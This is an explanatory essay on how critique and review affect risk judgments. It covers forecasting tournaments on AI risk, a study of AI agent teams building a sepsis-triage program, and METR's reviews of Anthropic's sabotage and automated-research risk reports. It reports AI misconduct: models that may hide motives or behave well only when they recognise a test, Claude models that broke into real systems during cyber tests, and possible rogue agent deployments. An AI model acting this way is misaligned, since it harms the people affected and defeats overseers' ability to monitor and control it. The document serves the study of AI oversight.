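Authors and judges may also think differently if they know they will have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on this kind of accountability in 1999 and found that it improves thinking only in some circumstances. People become more self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, want an accurate answer, and have a legitimate reason to ask how they formed their opinion. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they said.

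By this account, a review that begins after a report is finished is badly timed, because the authors have already taken a position. An organisation should tell the authors at the start that someone will question their reasoning. It can still choose reviewers who disagree with one another, as the hidden-profile experiments suggest, but it should not tell the authors which conclusion each reviewer favours.

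People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgment or for whether it proved right. In a ten-month forecasting tournament reported in 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Both kinds made forecasters more accurate than having none. Accountability for outcomes helped more, and its advantage grew over time. But forecasters accountable for how they reached their judgments shared knowledge that was more useful to others.

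An organisation assessing a rare catastrophe cannot hold people accountable for the outcome in time, so it has to rely on process accountability, which helped less. It also has to know which process to enforce. In a tournament, researchers can compare forecasters' habits with their scores, but an organisation without outcomes may enforce a method that does not work. For example, a manager who made analysts justify every departure from the ACH scoring rule would be making them ignore base rates.

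Process accountability is useful for errors that a critic can demonstrate. When authors have to show their calculations and supply their sources, a critic can find a multiplication error or a misquoted test report. Process accountability offers less protection against a wrong probability, because an author can give a fluent justification for almost any figure.

### Critics in teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents now write software, with some agents reviewing the others' work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reviews make a team as careful as one agent working alone. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but they could not do both.

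Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. Every agent was a version of Anthropic's Claude. The teams' programs missed more cases of sepsis than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught a share of cases that was 59 percentage points lower. With Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, but with two less capable models the gap was 5 points or less.

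Review did not consistently bring teams back to the level of a single agent. The researchers tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. Reviewers could send work back until they were satisfied, and in some versions they also had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file, worked better and was effective with three of the five models. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the teams did as well as single agents with all five. The same combination was the most reliable in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, though with one model it only partly closed the gap between teams and single agents.

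An agent could easily demonstrate the fault in the sepsis program by running it on patient records and counting the missed cases. But teams did this less often than single agents, and when they found missed cases, they were less likely to try to fix them. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help.

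The share of sepsis cases caught does not by itself measure good judgment, because a program that treated every patient would catch them all and greatly exceed the budget. The safety lead restored the priority that a single agent gave to safety, which is different from making the team better at telling who was ill. The results also come only from Claude models, and human reviewers may behave differently.

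Even so, a human review can divide responsibility in the same way. At the company with three safeguards, a different expert might review each one and correctly confirm that it misses 1 dangerous request in 100. All three experts could approve the safeguard they reviewed without asking whether the safeguards fail on the same requests. Someone needs both the responsibility for checking the final figure and the authority to send any part of the argument back.

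## Has adversarial exchange changed estimates of AI risk?

Arguments about catastrophic risk from AI depend on several disputed probabilities, and an error in a disputed probability is the hardest kind for a critic to demonstrate. People who sincerely disagree about the risk have tried to change one another's minds in a forecasting tournament, an eight-week collaboration and a round of published reviews. Researchers tracked estimates over time in the tournament and the collaboration, and the two sides hardly converged in either.

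### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

In 2022 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran a four-month forecasting contest on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about events within two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or risks to humanity in general.

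Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A prize for persuasion alone might have gone to someone who argued well for a wrong answer.

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of forecasts about the year 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for such questions. One substitute is to score forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts. This gives them a reason to take other views seriously, but it cannot expose a mistake that everyone shares.

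| By 2100, AI causes | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The experts were more pessimistic about every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and disease, so part of the gap may have little to do with AI. But the gap was much larger for AI than for the other threats.

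### Were the better forecasters more worried?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The organisers, by then the Forecasting Research Institute, compared those answers with the forecasts. Their *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
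|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts, who were the more worried group, did better on all four questions. All four outcomes resulted from the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the probabilities for all four would give a factor of about 65, but that would treat the outcomes as independent. The outcomes are evidence about how fast AI improves, which is only one of the things the two groups disagree about.

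Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy did not distinguish worried participants from sceptical ones. This comparison could have hidden a link confined to AI, because it mixed AI with topics such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, and four closely related questions on AI are too few to find such a link.

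### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the exchange had been too shallow. They suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying about AI, or that few of the experts knew enough about machine learning to make that case. One participant said discussion had declined over the months.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a March 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up designed partly to test these complaints. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. In April and May 2023 the researchers brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

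The researchers chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Because both groups were selected for their views, the medians do not represent experts in general. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

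The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's position. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
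|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but the exchange may have contributed little to the drop. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave that reaction as their reason. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which they might have learned from the exchange. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The researchers had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same two months without talking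 to the other side, so they cannot say how much of any change the exchange caused.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. In a final survey, each group summarized the other's best arguments, and the summaries largely matched what the other group had written. The one notable exception was that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first point, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This point is the reverse of the sceptics' own first argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

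The gap also shrinks when the question is broader. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being. The median probability of such an outcome by 2100 was 35% in the concerned group and 7.6% among the sceptics, a ratio of about 5, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe. Over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

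### What a crux is worth

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would then put the risk of catastrophe. The researchers worked out the risk that a "no" would imply.

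A crux is valuable if resolving it is expected to change an estimate by a lot. That depends on how likely each answer is and how far it would move the estimate. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 20% would raise it to 50% after a certain event. If the event has a 25% chance, the estimate must fall to 10% if it doesn't happen, and the expected size of the change is 15 points. If the event has only a 1% chance, the expected size of the change is about 0.6 points, even though the event would still raise the estimate to 50%.

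The researchers used a related calculation to find questions that would bring two people closer together. In this invented example, a concerned person and a sceptic disagree about both the risk and the crux:

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the risk now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 50% | 10% | |
| Estimate of the risk after a yes | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 |
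| Estimate of the risk after a no | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |

The researchers weight the two answers by their probabilities, using the geometric mean of the pair's odds on a yes. Here the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, which combine to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance of a yes. The expected gap is then a quarter of 24.5 plus three-quarters of 9.5, or 13.25 points, so the crux should close about 30% of the disagreement.

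The crux is expected to narrow the gap only because the two sides disagree about how likely a yes is. If both had put the chance of a yes at 25% and kept the same risk estimates for each answer, their present estimates would have been 15% and 1.75%. That gap of 13.25 points is the same as the gap expected once the answer is known, so the crux would not be expected to narrow it at all.

The best crux was whether a group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

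The pair of participants with the median result on this question estimated the risk at 22.9% and 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A yes answer would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more. A no answer would narrow it to about 19. The expected gap, weighted by the probability of each answer, is about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities, and reported a reduction of 5.35%, to about 21.5 points. On either measure, roughly 95% of the disagreement would remain after resolving the best crux they found.

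Several surprises together might change estimates more, but the researchers did not ask about combinations. Consistency also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because that chance alone would put the risk above 0.1% now.

Other cruxes show why more discussion might not have helped. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named researchers in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if world output grew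 by more than 15% in a year. Ten said it would make them more worried about AI, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference.

Researchers have kept looking for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 more questions. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast how AI would affect society given particular test results. A good crux can help people decide what evidence to collect, but it doesn't change their estimates until the answer is known.

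### One argument in six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, split the case for catastrophe into premises that readers could dispute one at a time, whereas the tournament and the collaboration asked people for a total probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) began as a public draft in April 2021. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

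| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
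| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. The format makes it easy to see how much a single disagreement matters. For example, a reader who accepts every probability except the third, and raises that one to 80%, gets about 10%.

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review Carlsmith's draft, and published a dozen of the reviews with some of his replies. The reviewers' overall risk estimates ranged from well under 1% to more than 75%. Because they had all read the same argument and answered the same questions, the premises helped them see where they disagreed, but their estimates remained far apart.

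Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. He objected in part to how Carlsmith had divided up the problem. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith lists a series of things that must happen for there to be a catastrophe. Lifland thought that safety could equally require a series of things to happen, and that Carlsmith's framing might bias everyone's estimates downwards.

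The choice of framing can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a reader thinks each of six steps is 80% likely. If all six are necessary for catastrophe, the risk is 26%. If all six are necessary for safety, the chance of safety is 26% and the risk is 74%. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned group had each begun their list of arguments with one of these framings.

This objection is easier to test than most because a reviewer could ask the same person to estimate the chance of catastrophe from one list of steps and the chance of safety from the other. If the two figures don't add up to 100%, the person can look for the mistake without waiting until 2070. When 21 superforecasters later reviewed Carlsmith's argument, the survey they completed included a question about whether splitting a claim into many stages makes it seem less likely than it is.

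By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The one-sentence note announcing the change gives no reason for it, so readers cannot tell whether an objection persuaded Carlsmith, or which one. The new figure was closer to Soares's view, but AI had also advanced during the year, and Lifland's review was not published with the others until that October. To show that review had worked, an author would need to record each change in a premise and the argument that prompted it.

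### Uncorrected errors or different starting points?

The two camps in the 2023 collaboration gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than a hundred, so at least one camp was badly wrong. Eight weeks of argument did not correct the error, and on this reading adversarial exchange failed at its purpose.

Karger and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for the tournament, suggesting that confirmation bias is stronger when people are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. However, someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only once it far surpasses people would show the same pattern. The most worried participants also overestimated how worried others were, but this does not show that they misjudged the risk.

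A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration drew a stronger conclusion. The reader argued that because the superforecasters had good records and little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, their refusal to do so was a strong sign that the case for worry was weak. But the tournament's superforecasters had given the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance, so a good record on other subjects is limited evidence of good judgment about AI.

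Alternatively, the two sides may have begun with different views of how the world works that a short exchange could not settle. The sceptics in the collaboration assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that the sceptics thought humanity was more resilient than the concerned group did, and that the groups disagreed about how well people would coordinate to regulate AI.

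Differences like these can persist even when people reason perfectly. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people with the same prior beliefs must agree once each knows the other's conclusion and knows that the other is rational. The theorem does not require agreement between people who start with different priors. Suppose one person starts with a 25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe and another with 0.1%, and both agree that a piece of evidence is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, they should move to about 77% and 1%. The gap between them triples in percentage points, even though they responded to the evidence in the same way.

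The collaboration supports this second reading more directly, because participants could mostly explain each other's views and still disagreed about what future events would mean. But priors can also be wrong, and a critic ought to be able to challenge the belief that the world changes slowly or that intelligence brings dominance. If the exchange left a mistaken prior unchanged, both readings are correct.

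Scientists also seldom change sides, even when they can run an experiment together. The people arguing about AI could mostly only exchange reasons. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent to test their rival theories. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

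The organisers could test the method by running the same eight-week process on a question whose answer they know and the participants don't. If participants moved towards the correct answer, the method works and the problem is with the question about AI. If they didn't, the lack of movement on AI would be less surprising, and organisations would have less reason to use the method for anything.

### Agreement is not accuracy

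Agreement between the two camps would not have shown that either was right, even though it would have looked like a success. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. A compromise of 2032 would still have been seven years too late, because AI reached that standard in 2025. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

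When two people who disagree both move to the midpoint of their estimates, their average expected Brier score (lower is better) improves, whatever the true chance is. For estimates of 25% and 0.1%, the midpoint is about 12.6% and the improvement is 0.0155. But an organisation can get the same improvement without a debate by averaging the two figures. And if the true chance was 0.1%, the person who was exactly right has moved to an estimate more than a hundred times too high.

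Most of the crux questions will have answers by the end of 2030, which will show which camp better understood the next few years of AI. That camp could still be wrong about 2100, because a forecaster who correctly predicts how quickly AI systems improve can still misjudge whether people will keep control of them.

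## What have outside reviewers found in AI companies' safety arguments?

An argument about one existing AI model gives a critic more to check than an argument about what AI might do by 2100. Since October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several arguments that particular models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. By May 2026, METR had reviewed three of them. It agreed with all three conclusions but found faults in the reasoning each time, and Anthropic corrected some of those faults. The corrections are good evidence that the reviews improved the arguments. METR's agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusions are true, because nobody knows how often METR would agree with a false conclusion.

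### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

In its first report of this kind, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes without being asked. It called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic made three general claims about the model: it is unreliable at highly complex tasks, cannot reliably hide its reasoning when attempting them, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe and argued that each added little risk. It gave no numerical probability because its staff did not think they understood the nine pathways well enough to agree on one.

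METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with access to the full report, including the passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public, as well as internal test data and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that it knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would be misleading. To check the answers, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it finished the review. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

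METR agreed that the risk was low, both for Opus 4 and for its successor, Opus 4.1. It raised three objections that it considered significant, meaning that they cast real doubt on part of the argument without changing the conclusion:

- Anthropic argued that a model with hidden motives would have to put them into words while working out how to conceal them. METR thought a model might conceal them without any written reasoning.
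- Anthropic relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour. METR thought it had underestimated how much the results could change if the model recognised that it was in a test.
- Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of the actions needed for some kinds of sabotage. The argument depended on this, because it relied on the model being bad at difficult tasks.

The most important correction was to Anthropic's account of how it had trained a model. AI developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. If training discourages a model from writing down harmful thoughts, a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not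 have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged "internal miscommunications" that had come to light only because METR asked. Anthropic had already moved away from such training in newer models, and says that working with METR sped up some changes in its practices.

METR could not have discovered this by reading the report, because the evidence was in Anthropic's records. The correction also depended on Anthropic being willing to check its first answer and admit it was wrong.

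An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The drop shows that Anthropic responded to criticism, but it is a poor measure of how much the argument improved, because the correction about training probably mattered more than several of the minor issues together.

### The internal review and the authors' reply

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the report. Samuel Bowman, the report's lead author, described the team's work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The team had the same information as the authors, checked their facts, and did its own analysis of many of the results. It disagreed with some of the report's framing but accepted its conclusion.

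In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) replied to both reviews. They largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they published the report without waiting for consensus. They did not identify which concerns they did not endorse, so readers cannot judge whether they had good reasons.

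Readers cannot treat the favourable reviews by Anthropic and METR as independent support. Anthropic sent METR a draft of its internal review soon after METR had started work, and both teams relied on evidence from the same company. METR might have reached the same view without seeing the draft.

The reviews also came too late to affect the model's release. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the report and reviews on 28 October. By then it had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the report does not cover.

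### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic prepared a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR completed its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. Anthropic had given METR a draft of another internal review and the full text of the report, including five passages withheld from the public. It had also answered more than two dozen questions.

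METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but less firmly than in 2025. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR marked its view of that claim as "Uncertain". METR's first major objection was that the tests might not be sensitive enough. They used artificial scenarios that a model might recognise, and they had missed minor misbehaviour that other people found, so they might have missed other examples too.

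The second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. It relied mainly on a small staff survey and made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results, though such goals could also arise at other stages. METR published its reviews of both versions, and METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original. Readers can see what changed and why, which they cannot do with Carlsmith's revised estimate.

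The revised report still had another fault. In 2025 Anthropic had listed the conditions for its argument to keep applying to new models. One was that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, because a rival might have weaker safeguards. METR noticed that Anthropic had left this condition out in 2026, although part of the argument still depended on it. Anyone could confirm the omission by comparing the two reports.

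Other explanations stayed private. For example, METR had asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic gave METR information about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection. The public cannot judge whether that information justified the withdrawal.

Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems that probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable of covert misbehaviour than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments. Both changes are reasonable, since an error that overstates risk still shows that the company's checks can fail.

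METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about a very small risk of one. The absence of smaller incidents is more informative, because a model with dangerous tendencies would probably cause many smaller incidents first. But METR had this evidence only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether the release was safe.

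### A survey of sixteen people

The third review covered a different danger, that AI might take over scientific research and speed it up enough to make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic claimed that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and all its less capable models. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, the company shared an internal review, some results from its monitoring of the pace of research, and the questions in the staff survey.

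METR again accepted the conclusion, but it considered the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey in which 16 employees estimated the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "<50% chance", which covered both 40% and zero. The survey therefore could not show that the chance was very low.

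Five of the 16 people surveyed first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant and reported that, afterwards, none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey even without strong pressure. Some people who gave reassuring answers may also have misunderstood the question, and nobody asked them to reconsider.

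The reported result was also wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no, as METR (2026) explains in its summary of the original review. METR's March review repeated the claim that all five had changed their answers. METR discovered the mistake only when it examined the survey more closely for its May review, although anyone with the individual replies could have proved the error.

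METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and had not addressed whether AI could greatly speed up progress without full automation. AI could do this, for instance, by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose what to study. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences, which assumes that AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but Anthropic had not argued for it and METR wanted evidence.

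METR expected Anthropic to correct the count of survey answers and to specify that the improvements to the model's tools would be "modest". In its updated review, METR therefore dropped the two objections those changes would settle. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the possibility missing from Anthropic's argument, because rewording cannot fix those problems.

### What kinds of fault did METR find?

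Most of METR's objections are of the kinds that a critic can demonstrate, or at least explain, without knowing the outcome.

| Type of fault | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Automated research (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty step | Treating the fact that users can trick the model as a sign that it can't do complex tasks | Inferring good behaviour from an earlier model, despite possibly important changes in training | Treating "below 50%" as support for "very low" |
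| Weak evidence | Practice audits in which the planted faults were easy to find | Artificial tests that a model might recognise | A survey of 16 people, with one answer miscounted |
| Omitted possibility | Motives that never appear in written reasoning | Dangerous goals that arise outside reinforcement learning | Much faster research without full automation |
| Wrong probability | No rival figure | No rival figure | No rival figure |

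The last row is empty partly because Anthropic described the risks in words. "Very low" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another. METR agreed with the phrase without saying what probability it had in mind, so the two organisations could differ by a factor of a thousand and still appear to agree. Rough ranges would have shown whether they disagreed and let METR check that the figures for the separate pathways were consistent with the total, though inventing a precise figure would not have made either organisation better informed.

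In 2026, METR's agreement also depended on its own tests and the models' public record, which were not in the arguments. METR explicitly denied in May that Anthropic had proved its case, but a reader who learns only that METR agreed may conclude otherwise.

### What happened afterwards

Later evidence supports METR's objection about partial automation. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. People were still doing much of the research, so the partial automation that Anthropic had omitted in February was a real possibility.

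The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The organisation that made the objection also gathered the evidence for it. The finding does not contradict Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, because faster research is not a catastrophe.

METR's doubts about artificial tests also look more important now. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

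METR had worried that a model might behave well because it recognised a test. In these incidents, models behaved badly in the real world while apparently treating it as a test. Both problems make behaviour in tests an uncertain guide to behaviour elsewhere. However, the incidents do not show that any model had persistent dangerous goals. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and a search through millions of transcripts found no other cases as serious.

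In an August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new rating covers newer models, so it does not show that the February rating was wrong. The report also disclosed that contractors had used Claude for eleven months without the company's bioweapon filters. METR's May review of the February report had excluded the sections on biological and chemical weapons, so METR's agreement gave no assurance about those sections.

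### From reading arguments to working inside the companies

Anthropic had considerable control over the first three reviews. It could check METR's text for confidential information before publication, and it could veto the 2026 reviews. It made no changes to the October 2025 or May 2026 reviews, and METR reworded one minor point in the March 2026 review to protect confidential information. METR was allowed to say publicly that the 2026 reviews were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one had never appeared.

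METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, went further by making its own assessment of AI systems in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that these systems could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

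None of the companies had the right to approve METR's report, but each could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. If a company withdraws whenever it expects a bad result, readers will see only the better results. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. These admissions help readers judge the report, but readers still can't know what METR left out.

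Outside review did not become routine after that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

METR later reviewed one section as part of its 11-week study. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

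According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A reviewer with only the public version would not have known about Anthropic's doubts.

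METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern if faster progress is itself the danger. But readers have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

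In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff are involved and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

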